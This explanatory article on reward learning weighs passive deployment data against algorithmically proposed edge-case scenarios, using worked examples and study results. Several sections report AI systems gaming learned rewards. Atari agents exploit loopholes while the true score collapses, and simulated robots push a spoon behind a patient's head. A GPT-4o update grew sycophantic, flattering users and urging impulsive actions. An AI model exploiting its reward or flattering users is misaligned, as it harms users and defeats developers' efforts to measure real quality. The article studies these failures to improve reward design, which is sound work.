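# When proposed edge-case scenarios beat passive data collection for reward learning

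## Two ways to collect judgements for a learned reward

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers from human judgements what counts as good behaviour. It produces a reward model, a function that scores how good a situation or behaviour is. A robot can plan movements that score highly, and a developer can train a chatbot to give answers that do. Developers learn this function from human judgements because it is hard to write by hand. The engineer of a self-driving car would have to put a number on every trade-off between safety, speed, comfort and the law, while a passenger who has watched two lane changes can usually tell which was better. Similarly, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

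Collecting judgements takes time and money, so a developer has to decide which cases people should judge. The developer can collect passive data, which are cases that arise in deployment or ordinary operation and that people judge as they come. Or an algorithm can propose scenarios, building or choosing cases because judgements on them should improve the reward model. How to split the labelling budget between the two depends first on what the reward model can learn from a single judgement.

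### From a comparison to a reward

A reward feature is a property of a situation that the true reward depends on. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) used a driving simulator in which the features were the car's distance from the centre of its lane, its speed, its heading and its smallest distance to another vehicle. The reward was a weighted sum, w · φ, where φ is the list of feature values and w is the list of their weights. Reward models for chatbots often have the same form, except that nobody names the features. A network turns a question and an answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 in the language model LLaMA 7B), and a final layer computes their weighted sum.

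The usual judgement is a comparison. A person sees behaviours A and B and picks one, and the record of that choice is one training example. To learn from it, an algorithm needs a rule for how choices depend on rewards. Most projects use the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(w · (φ(A) − φ(B))), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A person is equally likely to choose either of two behaviours with equal rewards, and becomes more likely to choose the better one as the gap in reward grows. Suppose a robot loses 0.2 points for each square it crosses and a further point for each square of grass. Route A crosses 12 squares of dirt and scores −2.4. Route B crosses 8 squares, two of them grass, and scores −3.6. The gap is 1.2, so the formula gives a 77% chance that a person picks route A. In practice the weights are unknown, so the algorithm looks for the ones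 that make the recorded choices most probable. This is logistic regression on feature differences.

Bıyık and colleagues point out that a comparison between two options carries at most one bit of information. The answer can only change the weights of features on which A and B differ, because a feature with the same value in both cancels out of the formula.

### A robot that never met lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where this matters. Alice, an engineer, is programming a robot to reach a target across open ground. She expects dirt and grass, and tests the robot on a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. Her reward gets the robot to the target quickly and mostly off the grass, so it looks right. In deployment, 5% of the ground is lava. Alice's reward doesn't penalise lava, so the robot drives straight through it.

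A reward with a heavy penalty for lava and a reward with none produce the same behaviour on Alice's test map. Alice wrote her reward by hand, but comparisons between lava-free routes would have left the same gap. If the number of lava squares is added as a third feature of routes A and B above, it is zero for both, so the chance that a person picks route A is 77% whether the lava weight is 0 or −100. Ten thousand such comparisons could determine the grass weight quite closely but would leave the lava weight at its starting value.

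One comparison that includes a shortcut across lava would be more informative. Suppose route C crosses six squares, one of them lava. Without a lava penalty, the formula gives a 77% probability that a person prefers C to A. The person picks A, and the fitted lava weight drops below zero. A map with lava on the short route is an edge case for Alice's robot, meaning a situation in which optimising the current reward model leads to bad behaviour.

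Such a gap can also come from features that always agree in training, as well as from an absent feature. In another version of the example, the robot has two terrain sensors whose readings always match in training, so judgements can establish only the sum of the weights on the two readings. In deployment, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. The robot's route then depends on how the sum is divided between the two weights, which no judgement has tested. Coverage, meaning how much of what can happen in deployment appears among the judged cases, therefore depends on combinations of features as well as single features.

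Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot treat Alice's reward as evidence of what she wanted and plan for the worst case among the rewards that fit this evidence. In simple maps, this kept the robot out of the lava. The same caution would keep it away from a giant pot of gold, and they expected follow-up questions to the designer, which need a case to ask about, to be key.

### Four sources of cases

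Cases can come from deployment logs or from a scenario generator, such as a parameterised simulator, a learned world model, or a language model. A team can sample cases from either source at random or choose the ones it expects to be most informative.

| | Taken at random | Taken because they should be informative |
|---|---|---|
| From deployment logs | Random log cases | Searched logs |
| From a generator | Random scenarios | Proposed scenarios |

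Searching logs and proposing scenarios both require an acquisition function, the score an algorithm uses to decide which case to show next. A common score is the current model's uncertainty about the answer. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives an example in which a classifier learned to tell baseball from hockey using a fixed pool of online posts. After 30 labels, it reached 81% accuracy when the algorithm picked the posts it was least sure of, and 73% when the posts were picked at random. Searching makes a rare case easier to find, provided the log contains it. Alice's test records contain no lava, so no acquisition function can find a lava case in them.

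Proposed scenarios differ from random log cases both in where they come from and in how the algorithm picks them, so a direct comparison is hard to interpret. Suppose Alice's team judges 500 cases from each source, and lava lies on the robot's short route once in 5,000 real trips. The 500 random log cases will most likely include no such trips. The simulator puts lava on the short route in one map out of 25, so 500 random maps give about 20 useful judgements. An algorithm that searches for such maps might give 300. A reward model trained on those 300 will easily beat one trained on the logs. A model trained on the 20 quite possibly will too, because a few judgements are enough to show that people dislike lava.

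The advantage of proposed scenarios over random log cases is thus the sum of two gains. The first comes from using generated scenarios instead of logged cases (random scenarios against random log cases), and the second from choosing the scenarios well (proposed scenarios against random scenarios). Separating them requires a random-scenario baseline, which is a trial with scenarios drawn at random from the same generator. The distinction matters for the budget because the first gain takes a simulator and a random number generator, while the second takes an acquisition function and more computing. Choosing scenarios can also slow people down. In one of the user studies by Bıyık and colleagues, the algorithm needed about 45 seconds to produce each question, and several participants complained.

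How much is gained by choosing cases varies widely. Settles describes a laboratory robot that designed its own experiments on yeast, for which King and colleagues (2004) reported costs 100 times lower than with randomly generated experiments. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no benefit. The researchers trained language models on comparisons between the models' own answers, selecting the pairs either by uncertainty or at random from the same pool. Selecting by uncertainty brought no consistent gain in how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers, and each round took about 20 times as long. They tested one selection method on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with AI judges in place of people, so larger models or other methods may behave differently. Still, the contrast with the yeast robot fits the arithmetic of the lava maps. Choosing cases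 helps when informative ones are rare in the generator's output and adds little when a random draw is already likely to be informative.

### Where the idea came from

The practice of asking about constructed cases began in learning theory. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied learners that can make membership queries, in which they put any case to a teacher and ask whether it belongs to an unknown set. In a poker example, the learner makes up two hands and asks whether the first beats the second. Angluin contrasted this with a learner that receives random cases from some distribution and has to be right only about most of what that distribution produces. This looser standard can be far easier to meet. Finding one hidden string among all strings of n binary digits can take 2ⁿ − 1 membership queries, whereas a number of random cases that grows linearly with n is enough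 to be approximately right. Fewer cases are enough because the looser standard allows mistakes on strings that rarely turn up, but Alice needs the learned reward to be right about lava even if lava rarely turns up.

Roboticists took up the idea some twenty years later. *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) let a learner ask for demonstrations at particular states. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) used active ranking to reduce the number of questions to an expert, and *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) had a robot ask about a selection of its own attempts at tasks such as grasping. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) synthesised the comparisons themselves, with other vehicles moving in the scene. Its algorithm learned a driving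 reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not synthesise them. Later methods construct hypothetical behaviour with a learned model of the world (*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) or propose whole environments in which the current reward is likely to fail (*Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan, 2021).

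### What the choice turns on

The first consideration is how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use, which is called the deployment distribution. If a situation makes up a fraction p of this distribution and each judgement costs c, getting one judgement on it from randomly sampled logs costs c/p on average. At a dollar per judgement, that is two dollars for grass that appears on every second trip and 5,000 dollars for lava that appears on one trip in 5,000. The robot also has to encounter the lava before anyone can judge what it did. However, regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one, grows with how often a mistake occurs, so a rare mistake is worth spending money on only if it loses a lot of true reward each time.

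Proposing scenarios also costs money, however, because somebody has to build and maintain the generator, and the search takes computing time. If each proposed map costs 20 dollars in total, a lava map is still 250 times cheaper than waiting for lava to appear in the logs, but a grass map is ten times more expensive than waiting for grass.

Label noise, the rate at which a person's judgement differs from what they would say on reflection, can undo part of the saving. It may well be higher on artificial cases. Settles recounts an early system that asked people to read handwritten characters it had generated, many of which were hybrids that resembled no real symbol. An answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits, and one that is wrong 25% of the time at most 0.19. If those were the error rates for familiar and artificial cases respectively, it would take nearly three answers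 on artificial cases to match one on a familiar case.

The proposal distribution, which is how often each kind of situation occurs among the proposed scenarios, also differs from the deployment distribution. A reward model trained mostly on lava maps may score ordinary ground inaccurately. Logs differ from deployment too. Liu and colleagues explain that behaviour changes once a developer optimises it against the reward model, and that the new behaviour may be rare or absent in logs of the old behaviour.

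The last quantity is what the generator can vary. If a simulator offers only dirt, grass and water, neither random sampling nor search will produce lava, and judgements on its maps will leave the lava weight unchanged, as Alice's tests did. He and Dragan state a similar condition for their own method, which works best when the development cases include every scenario that will occur in deployment. Angluin pointed out a related difficulty in 1988, that a system might be unable to produce a full X-ray showing the tumour features it needs to ask about. Deployment can include terrains that nobody listed, which is the best reason to keep paying for some passive data even where proposed scenarios are cheaper.

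## Estimating what deployment data will miss

Before paying for any judgements, a team can often work out whether its reward model will learn about a given feature from passive data. This requires a rough estimate of how often the feature occurs and a short calculation.

### How long a rare case takes to appear

Suppose ice covers part of the short route on one of every 10,000 trips that Alice's robot makes. If ice appears independently on each trip with probability p, the chance that n trips include no ice is

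(1 − p)ⁿ

If one trip in 10,000 is icy, a team that logs 10,000 trips will record one icy trip on average, but has a 37% chance of recording none. The robot has to make about 30,000 trips to bring that chance down to 5%.

Alice can estimate p without judged cases by counting icy trips in unlabelled logs, or by looking up in weather records how often the paths freeze. If none of the n logged trips were icy, she can still put an upper limit on p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 3,000 ice-free trips, Alice can be 95% confident that ice appears on fewer than one trip in 1,000. For a fleet that makes 50,000 trips a day, that still allows up to 50 icy trips a day.

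Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not show up in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero does not prove a drug harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to logs. If Alice's ice detector recognises only half of the icy trips, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the robot made its 3,000 trips in a single month, trips on the same day shared the same weather, so n is closer to 30 than to 3,000. She can then rule out only ice on more than about one day in ten, and if the month was July, she cannot apply that bound to January.

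### Seeing a case is not enough to learn from it

One icy trip tells the team that ice occurs, but the reward model needs a weight for it. How closely a comparison pins down that weight depends on its Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown number. Under Bradley and Terry's choice formula, one comparison carries

s(1 − s) · d²

where s is the predicted probability that the person picks behaviour A, and d is the difference between A and B in the feature. The information from separate comparisons adds up. The standard error of the weight, which is the typical size of the estimation error, is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

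Suppose two routes are equally good except that one crosses a square of ice and the other crosses none. Then d is 1, and s is 0.5 if the ice weight is near zero. Each comparison provides 0.25 units of information about the ice weight, so 16 comparisons provide 4 units and give a standard error of 0.5. Alice's robot loses 0.2 points per square travelled, so a five-square detour loses 1 point, or two standard errors. Sixteen comparisons are therefore just enough to distinguish an ice penalty of that size from no penalty. Comparisons in which the routes don't differ in ice add no information about the ice weight. If only one random comparison in 10,000 has routes that differ in ice, the team needs about 160,000 comparisons to get 16 useful ones.

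| How often the feature occurs | Episodes for a 95% chance of one case | Random comparisons for 16 useful ones, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 160 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 16,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,600,000 |

The right-hand column gives averages, so a team that buys 160,000 comparisons has only a slightly better than even chance of getting at least 16. For a 95% chance, it would need about 231,000.

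These figures also assume that people find the choice hard. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the information formula to reward models for chatbots and point out that a good comparison needs both a large difference in features and an outcome that is hard to predict. In their analogy, a match between a world chess champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. Choices about ice can be just as predictable. Suppose ice has a true weight of −5 and the icy route saves six squares. The formula predicts that about 2% of people will choose the icy route, so each comparison provides only 0.02 units of information, and reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes nearly 190 icy comparisons. If the icy route saved 25 squares, people would be evenly split and 16 comparisons would be enough again. An algorithm can construct such a balanced case, which a log would contain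 only by luck.

Alice may not need that much precision, though. If no detour in deployment is longer than 20 squares, every ice weight below −4 produces the same routes, so a more exact value would not reduce regret.

All of these numbers rise when judges are inattentive. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses a factor β to describe how strongly a person's answers depend on the reward, and in its model the information in each answer scales with β². If β is half what the standard formula assumes, each answer provides a quarter of the information, so 64 comparisons are needed instead of 16. This applies to a user's hurried thumbs-up as well as to a paid annotator's answer.

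### Features that never come apart

More data will eventually make up for rarity, but it won't separate the weights of two features that always vary together. When a reward has several features, the information becomes a matrix, the sum of s(1 − s) · d · dᵀ over all comparisons, where d is now the list of feature differences. The inverse of this matrix gives the variances of the estimated weights. For the two matching terrain sensors of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, N evenly balanced comparisons that vary both readings by one unit give a matrix whose four entries are all N/4. This matrix has no inverse, however large N is, so the comparisons can't determine how the weight is split between the two sensors.

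Features that nearly match can still be told apart, but only with many more comparisons. If the correlation between their differences is ρ, the number of balanced comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.5 rises from 16 to 16/(1 − ρ²), which is about 800 at a correlation of 0.99 and 8,000 at 0.999. Sixteen comparisons in which only one of the two features changes would give the same standard error.

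In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed how badly a robot can behave when its reward model learns from such data. They trained reward models for simulated robots on up to 52,326 comparisons, which were labelled without noise by a program that knew the true reward. With the largest datasets, the models predicted 93% to 98% of held-out comparisons correctly. They then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards and counted how often the robots succeeded at the task.

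| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, a robot arm brings a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the recorded runs approached from the front, so moving the spoon toward the back of the patient's head almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction, and it scored a robot that pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the head higher than one that fed the patient. In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to correlate slightly with success, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the poor behaviour above that of a robot trained on the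 true reward, so the problem was the learned reward rather than a failure to maximise it.

High accuracy on held-out comparisons did not rule out bad behaviour, because those comparisons came from the same kind of runs as the training data. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the answers, some reward models with 99.5% held-out accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. A team that tests its reward model only on a random sample of its logs can expect to miss the same kind of problem.

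The count of 52,326 also makes the data look richer than it was, because it comes from comparing every possible pair of just 324 runs. Comparing more pairs of the same runs doesn't add a run in which the spoon goes behind the head. Still, success at feeding rose tenfold between the smallest and the largest dataset. In a running task whose reward depends almost entirely on speed, the larger datasets also largely corrected the reward model's ranking of good and bad behaviour. More data can help if at least some of it separates the features.

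A later experiment removed such cases altogether. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, had a simulated robot arm handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking and pulling tasks, the larger cube was always red during training. When the researchers then swapped the colours, the accuracy of a standard reward model working from camera images fell from 83% to 17% in the picking task and from 100% to 5% in the pulling task. Chance accuracy was 50%, so the model was following the colour. In a version without images, increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 improved standard methods only marginally.

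Two changes helped. When Hwang and colleagues trained one image-based model on four tasks, two of which had a blue larger cube, accuracy after the colour swap rose to 53% for picking and 59% for pulling. They also attached a reason to each answer, such as "the cube is larger". In the version without images, this raised picking accuracy to 91% with 2,000 comparisons per task. In a smaller dataset, attaching reasons to a quarter of the answers raised it from 54% to 78%. A program wrote these reasons and always named the right feature, which real users may not do. A team that can build scenarios can address the problem more directly by showing people a small red cube next to a large blue one.

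### How logs become a biased sample

The system's own behaviour determines which cases enter the logs, so they are not a random sample of what can happen, although the arithmetic so far has treated them as one. Suppose Alice's reward model overstates the penalty for grass. The robot takes long detours to avoid grass, so nothing in the logs shows that crossing it would have been fine. People are more likely to notice an error in the other direction. A robot with no penalty for ice will drive onto ice, and people can then mark it down, but only after the harm has happened.

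Atari games provide examples of both. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) found that agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye when they learned only from comparisons of their own play. Random exploration covers too few of the games' states for the comparisons to be informative. Agents did much better in both games once the researchers added recordings of an expert player. In another experiment, the researchers froze the reward model and trained new agents on it, and in three games the agents found loopholes that raised the learned reward while the real score collapsed. When judging continued during training, the judge could mark such behaviour down once it became common, and the loopholes did not last.

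This correction can fail. Tien and colleagues tried a similar remedy in a preliminary test. In each of 50 rounds, they added ten runs of the latest robot to the comparisons and updated the reward model and the robot. The robot still performed poorly.

Chatbot users also decide whether to judge a reply at all, and few do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a Love reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. *WildReward* (2026) looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages. In a sample of 10,000 such messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 82% contained no feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

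The share of replies that contain a rare feature and also receive feedback is the feature's frequency multiplied by the feedback rate. If a feature appears in one reply in 10,000 and users react to one reply in 1,000, only one reply in ten million has both the feature and a reaction. Having a 95% chance of collecting at least one requires 30 million replies. If 18% of users instead comment on the reply in their next message, about 170,000 replies are enough.

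Volunteered feedback is also a poor guide to how often something happens. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on medicines advises against estimating how common a side effect is from spontaneous reports, and recommends the rule of three instead. Chatbot feedback can also mislead because the same person asks the question and judges the answer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives expertise as an example of a hidden trait that can influence both the question and the judgment. If doctors ask most of the medical questions and like terse answers, a reward model may learn that everyone with a medical question wants a terse answer.

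Estimates of how often edge cases occur also depend on which log they come from. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares WildChat, where people mostly used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, with LMSYS-chat-1M, which comes from a site where people go to test models. The LMSYS-chat-1M conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, so an edge-case frequency measured there could be far too high for an ordinary product.

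### Training on what users like

Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million examples from Meta AI, 100,000 of which had a Love reaction. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live use. But Meta had not optimised any of those versions for Love reactions, and doing so would be a harder test of the reward model.

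The researchers added the new reward to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They gave the Love reward a weight of 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one, and tested each live on at least a million prompts. The moderate version raised Love reactions by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness scores by 4%, while the aggressive version raised Love reactions by 28% and lowered helpfulness scores by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a Love reaction, since users often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. Saying goodbye was therefore correlated with pleasing the user in the logs, as red was with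 large in the cube experiment.

The Love reward also tended to penalise justified refusals. *WildReward* describes the same pattern in follow-up messages, where users complain after a model has rightly refused a sensitive request. At Meta, filtering such cases out of the training data made little difference, so the team relied on its separate safety reward. That reward came from expert comparisons on a curated set of adversarial prompts, so selected cases made up for a bias in the passive data.

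A similar problem reached ChatGPT's users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. This early assessment covers several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

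OpenAI's offline tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update. It completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April.

In this case, users' ratings rewarded agreeable answers, and the trial with users relied partly on the same ratings, so it tended to repeat the error. Calculating the chance of missing rare events would not have exposed the problem, because rarity did not cause it. More ratings would only have increased a reward model's confidence in the wrong pattern. Comparing answers that agree with the user to different degrees but give equally good advice could have separated agreement from quality, provided that the people judging them took the time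 to reflect.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) points to a similar bias in ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The researchers used a classifier to find conversations with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", in which users might lose some control over their own beliefs or choices. Users tended to rate these conversations favourably, at least in the short term, and the researchers warn about the incentives this could create in training. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

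### What passive data does well

The sycophancy case also shows that monitoring deployment can expose a problem nobody thought to put in a scenario. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback for two days, and by then it was clear that something was wrong. Its planned tests had missed the problem because none of them looked for it. Estimating how many such problems remain takes separate methods.

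People who judge a system in real use also have a stake in the result. A passenger who rates a ride has sat through it, and a user who asked how to fix a printer knows whether it now prints. Sometimes the behaviour a company records is very close to what it wants to improve. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes live tests in which training a video recommendation system on users' actual responses to its recommendations raised watch time by 0.610%, while training it on a reward model raised watch time by 0.537%. Computing limits may explain part of this gap, because the reward-model method could generate fresh recommendations for only 1% of users during training. Watch time is also an easier target than good advice, because the company can measure it directly.

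Passive judgements can take very little effort to collect. Meta's users supplied the labels for a million training examples in the course of ordinary chats, and nobody had to build scenarios or accept the extra label noise that proposed scenarios may bring. Logs are also the natural source for true frequencies. Alice needs p, the true frequency of icy maps, to judge whether to spend any of her budget on ice. She can't estimate it by counting icy maps in a simulator, because the programmer chooses how many there are.

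Searching the logs before asking for judgements also makes rare cases much cheaper to find. Suppose a simple filter based on temperature and wheel slip flags one trip in 100 as possibly icy, and catches 80% of the icy trips. One in 125 flagged trips then involves ice, so the effective p is 80 times higher than in the full log. At a dollar per judgement, getting 16 useful comparisons costs about $2,000 instead of $160,000. Han and colleagues did something similar when they raised the share of Love reactions from 0.1% of messages to 10% of the training data.

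The filter reduces the number of judgements needed, but not the number of trips. A filter that misses one in five icy trips needs a log of about 200,000 trips to find 16 icy ones. If Alice has 50,000 trips, she can expect it to find four, and a better filter won't find all of the other 12 she needs. To get them, her robot can make another 150,000 trips, or she can build 12 maps with ice on them.

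## Proposing scenarios in a simulated world

Alice still has to decide which 12 icy maps to build. The ice can lie on the short route or off to one side, and the detour can add two squares or fifty. Many of the possible maps would give the reward model no new information. Several research groups have written algorithms that choose scenarios inside a simulator, and most run a similar loop. The algorithm tracks which rewards still fit the judgements so far, searches for a scenario in which those rewards lead to different behaviour, asks a person about it, and updates. The methods differ in what the person supplies, which can be a revised reward, a demonstration, a label or a comparison, and in the acquisition function that ranks the scenarios.

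### Finding roads where the reward needs revising

Engineers usually design a reward by trial and error. They tune its weights until a car behaves well on a few test roads, find a road where it behaves badly, and tune again, sometimes after deployment. Assisted Reward Design, a method by He and Dragan, is meant to find such roads sooner. An algorithm proposes the next test road, and the designer revises the weights so that the car behaves well there.

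The algorithm treats the designer's weights as evidence about the true weights, using a rule from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues:

P(designer writes v | true weights w) ∝ exp(β · R(v, w))

Here R(v, w) is the true reward of the behaviour that the weights v produce on the roads tested so far. Designers are most likely to write weights that work well on those roads, and β sets how reliably they do so. The program uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a belief about w, which it stores as 500 candidate sets of weights.

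To rank a possible new road M, the algorithm computes the mutual information between the true weights and the designer's answer:

I(M) = H(w) − E[H(w | answer on M)]

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the belief is, and E is the average over the answers the designer might give. Suppose Alice thinks the penalty for crossing a square of ice is equally likely to be 0 or 4 points, which is one bit of uncertainty. On a map without ice, both weights produce the same route, so the designer's answer can't distinguish them and I(M) is zero. If the short route crosses one icy square and the way round adds five ordinary squares, with a penalty of 1 point in total, the two weights produce different routes. The designer's answer then shows which weight is right, so I(M) is one bit. I(M) is also zero on a map covered entirely in ice if every route crosses the same number of icy squares, even though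 that map looks like a harder test.

In the experiments, a car had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, and the roads differed only in the cars' starting positions and the placement of the cones. These variations gave about 274,000 development roads and 91,000 deployment roads. In the deployment set, the other cars started within a narrower range around the autonomous car.

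He and Dragan compared their method with two simpler ways of picking the next road. One drew roads at random from the development set, and the other picked the most "difficult" roads, scoring each by adding up 1 divided by the distance to every car and cone. They first used simulated designers, which were programs that knew the true weights and answered with some noise. Over nine rounds, the roads with the most mutual information led to significantly lower regret on deployment roads than either random or difficult ones. Some of the most useful roads had low difficulty scores, such as a fairly empty road with two other vehicles where the current reward made the car crash. Scoring by difficulty kept selecting crowded roads, which earlier revisions had probably already dealt with.

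The researchers then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The study produced 36 reward designs, from four rounds for each combination of three methods and three random seeds. Nobody knew the experts' true weights, so the researchers counted how often the resulting cars broke seven rules, such as hitting an object, leaving the track or braking too hard. The rewards from the proposed roads led to the fewest violations. The experts also rated how badly the car behaved on each new road, and they rated its behaviour as worse on the proposed roads than on the difficult ones.

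Although violations measure success, He and Dragan argue that searching for roads where the car breaks the most rules, which they note is common in industry, would miss many useful cases. Some of the roads that experts rated as the clearest failures involved no violation, and in several of these the car narrowly avoided a collision. Tailgating also breaks none of the seven rules, while braking hard breaks one but is right when there is an accident ahead. Near misses are informative because the designer has to decide how close is too close, whereas almost any plausible reward already penalises a crash.

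The same argument weakens the study's own main result, because a count of violations doesn't measure improvement in near misses. The experts' ratings partly make up for this, but they come from a small group of colleagues judging a simplified simulator.

The search also takes time. Each round, the program drew 64 candidate roads at random and planned a drive on each road for each of the 500 candidate sets of weights. These 32,000 plans took about four minutes because the simulator could plan hundreds of drives at once. Planning them one at a time would have taken about three and a half hours. The program proposed the best of only 64 random roads, so a better search might find more informative ones.

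### Choosing environments by the cost of a mistake

Mutual information measures how much an answer would reveal about the weights, and doesn't ask how much reward the robot would lose by getting them wrong. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ranked environments by that loss instead. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert demonstrates a task and an algorithm infers the reward that explains the demonstration. Their algorithm chooses the environment in which the expert performs the task next:

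max over T, min over π, of E[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)]

T is an environment, π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and R is a reward drawn from the current belief. V(π, R, T) is what the policy earns in that environment if R is the true reward, and V*(R, T) is the most that any policy could earn there. The difference is the policy's regret, and its average over the belief is Bayesian regret. For each environment, the algorithm finds the policy with the least Bayesian regret, which is the best policy for the average of the plausible rewards. It then picks the environment where this minimum Bayesian regret is largest.

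Alice's two guesses about ice show how this changes the choice. Suppose the penalty for crossing ice is equally likely to be 0 or 4 points, so the average is 2. With a five-square detour, which has a penalty of 1 point, a robot that acts on the average takes the detour. It loses that point unnecessarily if ice is harmless, so its Bayesian regret is 0.5. With a 15-square detour, which has a penalty of 3 points, the robot crosses the ice. If the ice penalty is 4, it loses 1 point more than it would have on the detour, so the regret is again 0.5. With a ten-square detour, the two options look equally good, and either choice has an even chance of losing 2 points more than the other, so the regret is 1. All three maps provide one bit of information if Alice answers without error, but the regret rule selects the ten-square detour.

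The rule also avoids wasted questions. If walls block every route, no policy earns more than any other, so the regret is zero and the algorithm never picks that map. Once the regret is zero in every environment, acting on the average reward is optimal in all of them, and the team can stop collecting demonstrations. But the rule picks the environment with the highest regret however rarely it occurs in deployment, so Alice would have to leave out maps that her robot will never encounter.

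Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrated the method with a maze containing three goals and several strips of lava. The algorithm could move walls but not the goals or the lava, and it received two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and the lava strips. When every demonstration took place in the same maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the other two remained unknown. More demonstrations in that maze would not have helped, just as more comparisons without lava don't help Alice.

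Random mazes failed too. The researchers placed a wall on each square with 30% probability, and some of the mazes cut the expert off from every goal, so the demonstrations contained no information. In a follow-up, they kept random walls out of the area where walls could trap the expert. After eight such mazes, the algorithm still hadn't found all three goals, because the best route kept leading to the same one.

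### How much of the gain came from choosing

The maze has few squares, so the program can represent its belief directly. For larger tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues approximated the belief with a set of separate reward estimates, one from each environment seen so far. They then chose the environment where their combined estimate did worst when judged by the separate ones. They tested this in a maze with continuous movement and on simulated robots whose gravity and body features they varied.

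Each method received 50 demonstrations. The adaptive method spread them over five environments, or ten in the maze, which it chose from a set of 20. A second method picked the same number at random from that set. A third method used one standard environment for all 50 demonstrations. The researchers then trained new policies on the learned rewards in ten test environments that none of the methods had used. On the scale below, 0 is a random policy and 100 is expert performance, and the ± figures are standard errors.

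| Task | Adaptive environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |

The adaptive method beat the single environment by 18 to 25 points in every task. Comparing both with the random method separates the gain from varying the environments from the gain from choosing them adaptively. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, random environments alone added 22 and 24 points, and adaptive choice added nothing. In the maze, random environments added 1 point and adaptive choice added 18. In Swimmer, random environments added 9 points and adaptive choice added 16.

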